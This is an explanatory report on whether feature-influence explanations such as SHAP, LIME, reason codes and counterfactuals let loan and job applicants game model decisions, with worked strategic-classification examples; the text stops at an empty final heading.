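# Can people use feature-influence explanations to game a model's decision about them?

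## What is a feature-influence explanation, and what counts as gaming a decision?

A feature-influence explanation lists the facts about a person that counted most in a computer model's decision, often with a number for how far each fact pushed the result up or down. Lenders in the United States must give something of this kind when they refuse credit, and researchers discuss similar explanations for job applications, university admissions and insurance prices. The applicant, meaning the person the decision is about, learns part of the reason for the decision and may also learn how to get a different one next time. Gaming means getting a better decision by changing the input to the model without changing the quality that the model's owner wants to measure.

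The models in this report turn a list of features, such as income, debts or the words on a CV, into a score. The decision-maker, the organisation that runs the model, grants the request if the score reaches a threshold. For example, an invented lender starts everyone at 50 points, adds 1 point for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 2 for every £1,000 of existing debt and adds 1 for every year at the current address. Its threshold is 65. An applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £12,000 and two years at the same address scores 50 + 30 − 24 + 2 = 58, so the lender refuses the loan.

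This lender could print its whole formula on the refusal letter, but many real lenders have no such formula. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees, so it has no single coefficient for income. Such a bank needs a separate "post-hoc" procedure that runs after the decision and describes it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that these procedures appeal to companies largely because they work for almost any model and do not require disclosing the model itself.

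### Influence scores: LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

A feature attribution, or influence score, is a number that measures how much one feature raised or lowered a particular output. LIME and SHAP, two of the many methods for computing it, are now routine tools for justifying credit decisions, according to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026).

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's scores by querying the model as often as needed, without examining its inner workings. To explain the score of a CV, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing, runs them through the model and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula to the results, with one weight per word and a cap on the number of words, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. This formula is the simple model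 g that minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where f is the real model, z runs over the altered copies, and π(z) shrinks as a copy becomes less like the original. The fitted formula is a surrogate model, a simple imitation of a complex one, and its weights are the explanation. If copies of a CV without the word "volunteer" tend to score 0.05 higher than copies with it, "volunteer" gets a weight of about −0.05.

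Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and labeled 94% of unseen posts correctly. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. A developer learns from this that the classifier needs repair, while an author who wanted the other label would learn which word to try deleting first.

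SHAP starts from the average score across applicants and divides up the gap between that average and the score of the applicant in question. Suppose the average applicant to the invented lender earns £35,000, owes £8,000 and has lived six years at one address, which gives an average score of 75. The refused applicant has 58, so there are 17 points to account for. For a model that simply adds up its features, and if the features vary independently, the SHAP value is the weight times the difference from the average, as Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show:

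| Feature | Weight × (applicant's value − average) | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Income (£1,000s) | 1 × (30 − 35) | −5 |
| Debt (£1,000s) | −2 × (12 − 8) | −8 |
| Years at address | 1 × (2 − 6) | −4 |

In more complicated models, features interact, so the credit each feature gets depends on the order in which one fills in the applicant's details. SHAP therefore averages over all possible orders. It is based on Shapley values, which divide a team's winnings among its members in game theory. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive attribution method that meets three conditions, one of which is that the pieces add up exactly to the model's output.

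Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the input with a baseline, a neutral starting point such as an all-black image. For each feature, it averages the slope of the output along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's distance from the baseline. A one-feature example from the paper, adapted here to lending, shows why the method uses the whole path. Suppose an applicant's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as savings grow from nothing to one month's pay, and stays at 1 beyond that. For an applicant who has saved two months' pay, the slope is zero, so a method that looked only at that point would attribute none of the score to savings. Along the path from zero savings, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The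 average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 attributes the full score of 1 to savings.

The methods can disagree about the same model and the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the entire output to the 1, while averaging over orders attributes half to each number. The researchers call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective". An influence score therefore depends on the method and the baseline as well as the model, and applicants rarely learn which method and baseline were used.

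### Reason codes on a credit refusal

Most refused borrowers receive a short list of standard phrases, which the credit industry calls reason codes, rather than SHAP values. In the United States, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Telling applicants only that they missed the qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender must name a factor that counted, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. But the lender need not describe how or why the factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence".

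The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another compares the applicant with those who only just passed. For a scorecard that adds up points, the comparison with all applicants is the same calculation as the SHAP one above. The invented lender would find shortfalls of 8 points for debt, 5 for income and 4 for residence, and would list the factors without the figures.

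The sample letter for credit-scoring systems in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* follows this pattern. It states that the application did not earn enough points and gives reasons such as "Type of occupation" and "Insufficient credit experience", but has no line for how many points were missing. If the lender also used a credit bureau's score, the letter has room for that score and its range, but this is not the lender's own score. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal left the regulation itself in place.

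### Counterfactual, local and global explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank refused a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year but would have granted it at £45,000. The paper's definition holds all other variables constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. A decision usually has more than one counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could truthfully tell its applicant that a debt of £8,500 instead of £12,000 would have brought approval, or that an income of £37,000 would have, since either change adds the missing 7 points.

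Bordt and colleagues illustrate the difference between influence scores and counterfactuals with a refused loan. An attribution amounts to saying that Mr Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal, while a counterfactual amounts to saying that he would have had the loan with €10,000 more. The counterfactual doesn't require describing the inside of the model, but it reveals a point on the other side of the decision threshold, which neither a SHAP value nor a reason code does.

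Apart from the lender's formula, every explanation so far in this section has been local, meaning it concerns the output for one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as global if every applicant would get the same one whatever their features, and local if it varies with the applicant. The lender's formula on a public website would be global, and so would a surrogate model that imitates a complex model across all inputs. Neither kind follows from the other. A past bankruptcy may decide a handful of applications and have no effect on thousands of others, so it could top one applicant's list and still rank low in an explanation of the whole model.

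### Gaming and improvement

Suppose the invented lender refuses two people who each owe £12,000, and lists debt first in both explanations. One works overtime and pays off £4,000. The other borrows £4,000 from a cousin, uses it to pay off part of a bank loan, and leaves the cousin's loan off the next application form. The model receives a debt of £8,000 in both cases and raises both scores from 58 to 66, enough for approval. The first person is now better placed to repay a new loan, but the second still owes £12,000.

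Paying off the debt is improvement, while hiding it is gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the distinction causally. An applicant improves if their response to the model causes a positive change in the true outcome, here the ability to repay, and games if the response changes only the prediction. Gaming therefore does not require a lie. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. Those accounts exist and the lender's data about them are accurate, but the accounts have no bearing on whether the person will repay.

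It is often hard to tell whether an action is gaming or real improvement. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If writing such code makes people better engineers, an applicant who does more of it improves. But if good engineers merely tend to write more of it, the extra contributions raise an applicant's score without improving their skill. Records of who contributed and who turned out well could look much the same in both cases. Even when a feature does not cause the quality the company wants, trying to change the feature can produce improvement, provided that the easiest way to change it is to acquire the quality. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a model that reliably rewards improvement is as hard as working out the causal structure behind the data.

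They caution that "gaming" implies something bad and "improvement" something good, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. Some scholars hold that people can have a legitimate claim to control over a decision about themselves whichever label applies. The definitions here separate the two only by whether the underlying quality changed.

An explanation meant to inform a loan applicant may also show the applicant how to game the decision, because "debt counted most against you" is equally useful to the person with the overtime and the person with the cousin. Wachter and colleagues list gaming among the reasons organisations keep their algorithms to themselves, along with trade secrets and other people's privacy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* judges counterfactuals to be among the explanations closest to what a rejected applicant can use, and for the same reason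 the most useful to someone who wants to game the model. Gaming could also do more harm than a few bad loans. If many applicants inflate a feature, it stops predicting repayment and the lender has to retrain the model. Honest applicants may then find that the advice they followed no longer works, which Avasarala and colleagues compare to moving goalposts. Bordt and colleagues discuss at length a different problem, in which the decision-maker falsifies its own explanations.

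### What an applicant needs to know

Whether an explanation can really be of such use depends on what the applicant can get out of it. Anyone who wants to turn a refusal into an approval, by fair means or otherwise, needs four pieces of information:

1. Which way to move a feature. "Length of residence" on a refusal letter does not settle this, although most people would guess correctly. "Type of occupation" gives much less to go on.
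2. How much the score responds. At the invented lender, £1,000 less debt is worth 2 points and £1,000 more income is worth 1. In other models the response may fade or stop, as it does for the saver who already has a month's pay in the bank.
3. How far away the threshold is. The refused applicant was 7 points short, so paying off £3,000 of debt would have led to a second refusal and paying off £3,500 to a loan.
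4. Which features the applicant can change at all. A record of missed payments can weigh heavily in a credit decision, and as *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* observes, no future effort will alter it. Only time adds years at an address, though an applicant can always misstate them.

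## How could a person use an explanation to change a decision?

An applicant who had all four pieces of information could calculate the easiest way to turn a refusal into an approval. Researchers call the study of this calculation strategic classification, and most build on the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper opens with a school that might use the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. The number is a good predictor, but books are cheap, so parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

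### The game between decision-maker and applicant

In the model, the decision-maker moves first and publishes its rule. An applicant with features x then chooses which features x′ to submit. The applicant's utility, meaning the benefit left over after costs, is

u(x′) = r·f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts x′ and 0 if it does not. The reward r is what a favourable decision is worth to the applicant, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. For the parents, c is the price of the extra books, and for someone who lies on a form, it includes the risk of being caught. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and refusal as −1, which fixes the reward at 2, while *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) lets the reward vary.

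The best response is the x′ with the highest utility. An applicant whom the rule already accepts has no reason to change anything. Anyone else does best to switch to the lowest-cost input that the rule would accept, provided the cost is less than r. Raising the score without reaching the threshold is a waste, and so is going beyond it. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) point out in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* that applicants who respond this way land exactly on the boundary between refusal and acceptance.

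Hardt and colleagues assume that an applicant's true quality stays the same whatever the applicant submits, so every change in their model is gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) instead allows a change in features to raise the real chance of a good outcome. Applicants make the same calculation in both models because their utility depends only on the decision and the cost of changing their features.

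### The cheapest feature to change

Suppose a decision-maker scores applicants on three features, A, B and C, each running from 0 to 100. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 60. An applicant with 40 on A, 60 on B and 65 on C scores 20 + 18 + 13 = 51, which is 9 points short. This applicant must spend 4 units to raise A by one point, 1 to raise B by one point and 2 to raise C by one point. These units could be hours or pounds, as long as the reward is measured in the same unit.

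| Feature | Weight | Cost of one point on the feature | Cost of one point of score | Change that closes the gap | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 40 to 58 | 72 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 3.33 | 60 to 90 | 30 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 65 to 110 | impossible |

Raising C to its maximum of 100 would bring the score only to 58. Raising A works but costs 72, while raising B works and costs 30. The heaviest feature is therefore not the best one to change. An applicant who learned only the weights, and started with the largest, would pay more than twice as much as necessary. (The SHAP values of this applicant would be a different set of numbers again.)

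Splitting the effort between features would take more effort than changing B alone, because each point of score takes 3.33 units of effort through B and at least 8 through any other feature. Shrivastava and colleagues prove the general rule for a linear score w·x (the sum of each feature times its weight) with threshold t. If each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to change, the applicant should change only the feature with the lowest ratio of that effort to its weight, raising it by (t − w·x) divided by the weight.

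The proof assumes that no feature reaches a ceiling. If one does, the applicant moves on to the feature with the next-lowest cost per point. If the applicant in the table needed 15 points instead of 9, B could supply only 12, at a cost of 40. The other 3 would have to come from A at a cost of 24, for a total of 64.

### When each further point costs more than the last

A fixed cost per unit is realistic for books, since the fiftieth costs about as much as the first, but less so for exam results, where going from 90 to 95 usually takes more work than going from 50 to 55. Researchers often assume instead that the cost is the sum of the squared changes, so doubling a change quadruples its cost. According to *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023), the straight-line distance between the old and new features, sometimes squared, is by far the most common cost in this literature.

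The best response to a quadratic cost takes a few lines to derive. Write δ for the list of changes and g for the gap t − w·x. The applicant needs w·δ = g and wants the sum of the δᵢ² to be as small as possible. In the cheapest plan, the last sliver of score must cost the same whichever feature supplies it, because otherwise the applicant could save by shifting some effort from one feature to another. A little more of feature i costs 2δᵢ per unit and adds wᵢ to the score per unit. So 2δᵢ/wᵢ must be equal for all features, which means that each change is proportional to its weight, δᵢ = k·wᵢ. Putting this into w·δ = g gives k·‖w‖² = g, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The best response is therefore to change the features by

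δ = ((t − w·x)/‖w‖²) w

For the applicant above, ‖w‖² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 and the gap is 9, so k is about 23.7. Raising A by 11.8, B by 7.1 and C by 4.7 brings the applicant's score to 60.

Some published versions of this formula mistakenly divide by ‖w‖ instead of ‖w‖². *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) does this when it states the result, although the proof of a later result in its appendix has the square. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) also omits the square. The two versions give the same result only if ‖w‖ is 1. In the example it is about 0.62, so an applicant who followed the formula without the square would stop at 56.5 and be refused again.

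This calculation treats all three features as equally hard to change. Ebrahimi and colleagues also solve the case in which the total effort is the sum of cᵢδᵢ², with a multiplier cᵢ for each feature. Each change is then proportional to wᵢ/cᵢ instead of wᵢ. With multipliers of 4, 1 and 2, the applicant would raise A by 6.5, B by 15.7 and C by 5.2. B again gets the most effort even though A has the largest weight.

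An applicant whose cost of changing a feature is quadratic does best to spread effort over every feature with some weight, while one with a fixed cost per unit of change does best to concentrate on a single feature. These costs depend on the applicant, so an explanation of the model can't show which applies, and two people who receive the same explanation for the same score may have good reason to act on it quite differently.

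### Which applicants respond at all

Suppose a favourable decision is worth 40 to the applicant in the table. Raising B costs 30, so the applicant gains 10 by doing it. At 3.33 per point, spending 40 raises the score by 12 points. Someone with the same costs and a score of 49 would therefore raise B too, but someone with a score of 45 would have to spend at least 50 and would do better to leave the application unchanged.

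Only applicants in a band just below the threshold respond, in this example those with scores between 48 and 60. Whenever unit costs are fixed, the width of the band is r times the highest ratio of weight to cost. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) derives a similar band for any cost that grows steadily with the increase an applicant needs.

The shape of the cost function determines how quickly the band widens as the reward grows. With fixed unit costs, quadrupling the reward makes the band four times as wide. With a quadratic cost, closing a gap of g has a cost of g²/‖w‖², so an applicant responds to a reward r only if g is less than ‖w‖√r, and quadrupling the reward only doubles the width. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) finds the same square-root relationship for a single feature. If the reward is 1 and the cost is γ times the square of the change, applicants manipulate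 only when they are within √(1/γ) of the threshold.

Even complete knowledge of the rule is therefore useful for gaming only to people who narrowly miss the threshold, not to those who have already passed or are far below it. The number of near misses depends on the applicants and the stakes. Other things being equal, a bank that lends large sums has a wider band of near misses than one that lends small sums.

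An applicant's distance from the decision threshold also affects whether they game or improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models applicants who can either manipulate their features or actually improve, with neither certain to work. Applicants near the threshold do better by manipulating, since they have little risk of falling short. Improvement is more effective, so applicants further away prefer it if it takes little enough effort. When improvement takes a great deal of effort, everyone who responds manipulates.

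A decision-maker that expects applicants to respond can raise its threshold in advance. Shrivastava and colleagues show that if everyone has the same costs and reward, raising it by exactly the width of the band restores the original decisions. In the example, the new threshold would be 72. Applicants who started at 60 or more could still reach it at a cost of at most 40, but for those who started below 60, the cost would exceed the reward.

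This defence makes approval harder for people who deserved it in the first place. Someone with a score of 62, who used to pass without doing anything, now has to spend about 33 on raising B. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost that qualified applicants must bear to be accepted the "social burden". They prove that, for a broad class of costs, this burden rises whenever a decision-maker becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming. They also doubt that real people respond in exactly the optimal way, so the band and the shifted threshold are best read as showing what a very capable applicant would do.

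### When the explanation names an input that would succeed

So far the applicant has needed the weights, the threshold and some arithmetic. A counterfactual explanation removes most of that work. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) gives the example of an online car insurance simulator. If a customer does not qualify for a deal, the simulator could show a set of details that would qualify. The customer can use these without knowing anything else about the insurer's rule, and only has to decide whether the deal is worth making the changes needed to match them.

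Suppose the decision-maker tells the applicant in the table, "you would have passed with 90 on B". The applicant can act on this without knowing any of the weights, and will do so because the change costs 30 and the reward is 40. But the decision-maker could just as truthfully have said, "you would have passed with 58 on A". That change costs 72, so an applicant who knew nothing more would give up, even though changing B would have cost only 30.

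Choosing the counterfactual with the smallest change does not solve this problem, because the smallest change may not be the cheapest for the applicant. If the decision-maker minimises the total points changed, it recommends raising A by 18, since A has the largest weight. If it minimises the straight-line distance, it recommends the mixture of 11.8, 7.1 and 4.7 from the quadratic formula, which would cost this applicant about 64 at the unit costs in the table. Both changes cost more than the reward. To find the change to B, the decision-maker would have to know what changing each feature costs the applicant, or offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose.

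The decision-maker may also have its own reasons for preferring one counterfactual to another. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that it picks the change that benefits it most from those an applicant would be willing to make. They defend this by arguing that a more demanding change, such as a larger reduction in debt, is likely to leave the applicant better off in the long run. That argument depends on their assumption that people who change their features become as likely to repay as people who already had those features. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, and it doesn't hold for the borrower who moves a debt to a cousin.

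Vo and colleagues show that if the decision-maker recommends a change and truthfully states the resulting prediction, an applicant who either makes that change or does nothing can't end up worse off, because the applicant is comparing two known outcomes. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) contrasts this with research in which people see only feature weights and have to infer what each change would gain them. Evidence that people handle weights badly therefore does not show that they would handle a recommended change badly.

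### Where the plan can fail

An applicant who works from weights or influence scores may misjudge how much a change will raise their score. Suppose an explanation suggests that each point on B adds 0.5 to the score, when it really adds 0.3. The applicant raises B by 18 points, at a cost of 18, but reaches only 56.4, which is still below the threshold. Vo and colleagues prove that a surrogate model is guaranteed never to cause such losses, whatever the applicant's costs, only if it never overstates the gain from a change that would help. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee this.

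In a non-linear model, the slope may also change as the person's input changes, and there is usually no formula for the best response. Geary and colleagues compared two ways of searching for one on a public dataset of borrowers. The first followed the slope of the model's score minus the cost, and the second looked directly for the lowest-cost input that would pass. On one kind of neural network, not trained to resist gaming, the first method found a worthwhile change for 27% of the people in the data and the second for 80%. On another kind of network, both methods found one for about 61%. Both had full access to the model, so an applicant may miss a good plan even when the explanation leaves nothing out.

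Not knowing the threshold causes other mistakes. Suppose applicants know the weights but have heard only that the threshold is between 55 and 65. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies cautious applicants who act only if they are sure to succeed, which here means reaching 65. The applicant with 51 would need 14 more points, at a cost of 56, and so gives up a plan costing 30 that would have worked. Someone with 62, who would have passed anyway, spends 10 on B to be safe. A less cautious applicant might spend enough to reach 55 and still be refused.

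Hikri and Rosenfeld find similar effects when the weights are uncertain. In their example, a firm announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but doesn't say which. Candidates who are good at only one have to prepare for both, and some will decide it isn't worth the effort.

This uncertainty can also hurt the decision-maker. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers applicants who must estimate a secret rule and respond to their estimate. If the decision-maker designs the rule assuming that applicants know it, small errors in their estimates can make its decisions much less accurate.

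The applicant may be unable to change the cheapest feature. If B were a record of missed payments, the next cheapest option would be A, but its cost of 72 is more than the reward. For applicants who can change only A and C, the band shrinks from 12 points to 5 and no longer includes the person with 51.

Verification can stop a plan that looks easy. An applicant can easily type a higher income into a form, but if the lender takes its figure from payslips, the model never receives the false one. The applicant would have to forge a payslip instead, which may be far harder and riskier.

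Finally, the decision-maker may retrain the model while the applicant is still carrying out the plan. Suppose many people have been inflating B, so the decision-maker cuts its weight from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises the weight of A from 0.5 to 0.6. The applicant comes back with 90 on B, as planned, but now scores 24 + 18 + 13 = 55. The applicant has used up the 30 and is still rejected. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models applicants in this position, who respond to a weighted mixture of past rules instead of the current one. A counterfactual explanation describes an input that the old model would have accepted, but the new model may reject that input unless the decision-maker promises to honour the explanation.

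## Does a high influence score show a person what to change?

The calculations in the last section used the model's weights, which give the effect of raising a feature by one point. An influence score instead measures how much the applicant's current value for a feature contributed to the model's output. An applicant who uses the scores to decide what to change may therefore choose the wrong feature, or change the right one in the wrong direction.

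### Influence scores for the three-feature applicant

The applicant in the last section had 40 on A, 60 on B and 65 on C, was 9 points short, and could close the gap most easily by raising B to 90. Suppose the average applicant has 50 on A, 60 on B and 50 on C, and the three features vary independently. We can then calculate the SHAP values as we did for the invented lender in the first section.

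| Feature | Weight × (applicant's value − average) | SHAP value | Cost of closing the gap with this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × (40 − 50) | −5 | 72 |
| B | 0.3 × (60 − 60) | 0 | 30 |
| C | 0.2 × (65 − 50) | +3 | impossible |

The values add up to −2, the gap between this applicant's score of 51 and the average of 53. They account for that gap correctly, but they are a poor guide to what to change. B's value is zero only because the applicant is average on B, and each extra point on B would still add 0.3 to the score. A has the largest negative value, but an applicant who chooses to change A for that reason pays 72 instead of 30. Another point on C would still add 0.2, even though C's value is already positive. A lender that chose its reason codes by comparing applicants with the average would name A and leave out B.

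An applicant who knew the averages could work out some of the weights. Dividing −5 by −10 gives A's weight of 0.5, and dividing 3 by 15 gives C's weight of 0.2. The applicant can't recover B's weight, which matters most, because the calculation is zero divided by zero, which is consistent with any weight.

The same thing happens in models that add up a separate curve for each feature. In such a model, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height across all applicants, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). The SHAP value therefore doesn't show how steep the curve is at the applicant's value.

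Even the sign of a SHAP value can depend on the other people in the data. Vo and colleagues give the example of a model with the output x₁ − x₂², where a lower output is better for the applicant. At x₂ = 4, the slope with respect to x₂ is −8, so the applicant should raise x₂. If other people's values of x₂ are spread evenly from 2 to 5, the SHAP value of x₂ is −3. If they are spread evenly from 2 to 8, it is +12, although the applicant should still raise x₂.

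### Why a slope misleads over larger changes

Knowing the slope would solve the problem in a linear model, because the slope is the same everywhere. In a curved model it changes as the applicant moves. Vo and colleagues use the function

g(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1

where a lower output is again better, as with an insurance premium. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.81 and the slope, 4x³ − 2x, is −0.5. Someone who extended that slope in a straight line would expect a step of 1 to lower the output by 0.5. In fact the output at x = 1.5 is 3.81.

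The slope does give the right direction for a short step. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the output by 0.043, close to the 0.05 that the slope implies. But the curve reaches its lowest point of 0.75 at about x = 0.71 and then climbs steeply, so no change in x could have lowered this applicant's output by more than about 0.06.

In some models, the slope doesn't help an applicant choose even a tiny change. A decision tree sorts applicants into boxes and gives everyone in a box the same output, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and its output jumps at the edges of the boxes. The credit model of the bank in the first section combines several hundred of these trees. An applicant there might raise a feature several times with no effect and then gain a lot from one more small increase.

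### Approximations that overstate the gain

A surrogate model such as LIME's can be safe to act on, whatever the applicant's costs, only if it never overstates the gain from a helpful change, as the last section mentioned. In symbols, with g as the real model, f as the surrogate, x₀ as the applicant's present input and lower outputs better, Vo and colleagues require that

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

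for every x that would really lower the output.

To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose the surrogate shows a gain of 10 from a change that really gains 6. There could be an applicant for whom this change costs 8 and every other change costs too much. That applicant makes the change, expecting to come out 2 ahead, and ends up 2 behind. The condition is not sufficient, because a surrogate could meet it and still show a gain from a change that does harm. Vo and colleagues also prove that a surrogate is always safe if it never overstates the gain from any change, helpful or harmful.

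In their worked example, an insurer predicts a customer's risk as x². A customer with x = 5 has a predicted risk of 25, and the insurer explains this with the straight line that touches the curve at that point. According to the line, each unit off x lowers the risk by 10. Lowering x costs the customer 9 per unit for the first three units, and the cost rises quickly after that, so the customer cuts x to 2. The risk falls by 21, from 25 to 4, but the effort costs 27. The customer would have done best to cut x by half a unit, for a net gain of 0.25.

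Vo and colleagues simulated how often people would make themselves worse off by acting on a surrogate as if it were the true model. The true model was x⁴ − x² + 1, and the 100 simulated people started at values clustered around zero. The penalty for changing was between 1 and 1.2 times the square of the change. When the surrogate was a Taylor expansion, a formula that matches the model's output, slope and curvature at the starting point, 49% made themselves worse off, compared with 95% when it was LIME. Nobody ended up worse off when the decision-maker instead recommended a change and stated its true result.

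A Taylor expansion can mislead someone who starts at x = 0.1 with a cost factor of 1. The curve bends downwards near zero, so the expansion falls faster and faster as x grows. Under the expansion, moving to x = 1.73 would lower the output by 2.83 at a cost of 2.67, so the move looks just worthwhile. In fact, it raises the output from 0.99 to 7.02.

These percentages come from an invented model with one feature, whose curve turns sharply upwards just beyond the range where most people start. The simulated people trusted the surrogate completely and calculated perfectly. A real applicant might well notice that the predicted gain looked too large, or stop after a small step brought less than expected. The simulation shows that a faithful local approximation can mislead most people, but it doesn't estimate how many loan applicants would be harmed.

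### Features that interact or move together

So far each feature has acted on its own. Suppose instead that a lender adds 20 points for applicants who have both a permanent job and three months' pay in savings, and nothing for those who have only one of the two. Half of all applicants have the job and half have the savings, independently of each other. An applicant with neither gets a SHAP value of −2.5 for each feature. Getting only one would add nothing and getting both would add 20 points, so the applicant would be wrong to read the equal values as two separate, modest gains. For an applicant who already has the job but not the savings, the SHAP value of savings is −7.5, and building up the savings would add the full 20 points.

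*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out that SHAP explains a prediction relative to a background population, not the move from one input to another. The paper proposes a method for explaining that move. When features interact, the gain from a move depends on which features change together, and one number per feature can't show that.

Applicants may also be unable to change one feature without changing another. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes a borrower who could get credit with either a higher income or more time in the same job. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets length of employment to zero, while waiting for a pay rise at the current job increases both. An explanation that lists the two features separately does not show the borrower that changing jobs may offset part of the benefit of the higher income.

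Correlation causes a different problem when the model is trained. If salary and pension contributions always rise and fall together, one model might use only salary and another only pension contributions, yet both would make the same decision about every applicant in the data. SHAP would attribute all the influence to salary in the first model and to pension contributions in the second. Someone who overstated only their salary would succeed against the first model but not the second.

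Chance can determine which of the two models a lender ends up with. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking taken from a single model can be faithful to that model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed may put another feature at the top. The paper compares naming income as the main reason for a refusal in such a case to flipping a coin. Retraining can therefore spoil an applicant's plan even when nobody has gamed the model.

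### Why useful advice can't always change smoothly

A better attribution method might not avoid these problems. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models no method can both provide recourse and be robust, although both properties seem reasonable.

The first property, recourse sensitivity, applies when an applicant could get a satisfactory result by changing their features by no more than a fixed distance. The attribution must then point towards a change that works. Only its direction matters, not its length, and if no change within that distance would work, the attribution can be anything. The second property, continuity, means that a tiny change in the input produces only a tiny change in the attribution, so two nearly identical applicants should receive nearly identical explanations.

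A model with a single feature x and output x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose applicants want to raise their output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. An applicant at x = 3 has to increase x, since decreasing it would lower the output, so the attribution there must be positive. An applicant at x = −3 has to decrease x, so the attribution there must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between −3 and 3. But everyone in that range can succeed by moving one way or the other. Someone at x = 0, for instance, can move 2 in either direction and reach an output of 4. An attribution of zero doesn't indicate a direction, so it fails any applicant who receives it.

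The full theorem needs only mild assumptions. What the applicant wants must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. Some starting output must leave the applicant dissatisfied, and some other output must satisfy them. The range of possible inputs must also be large enough to allow a move longer than the applicant's maximum distance. Under these conditions, there is some continuous model for which every attribution method lacks one of the two properties.

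Fokkema and colleagues also built a practical example, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their model accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the two are equally bright, either darkening or lightening the background would help. For a rejected picture of this kind, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages slopes over slightly altered inputs) all produced flat maps, and following them would not have changed the result.

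This theorem is less of an obstacle to gaming than it may seem. It proves that the problem arises for some models, though Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models in practice to have inputs where it arises. A method can also avoid the problem by giving up continuity, which they recommend if the purpose is recourse. Its explanations would then change abruptly at certain points, but each applicant could still get a direction that works. Another solution is to give each applicant several possible directions instead of one.

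The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted. The nearest accepted input then changes smoothly from one applicant to the next. A linear score with a threshold meets this condition.

### When SHAP is no better than a guess

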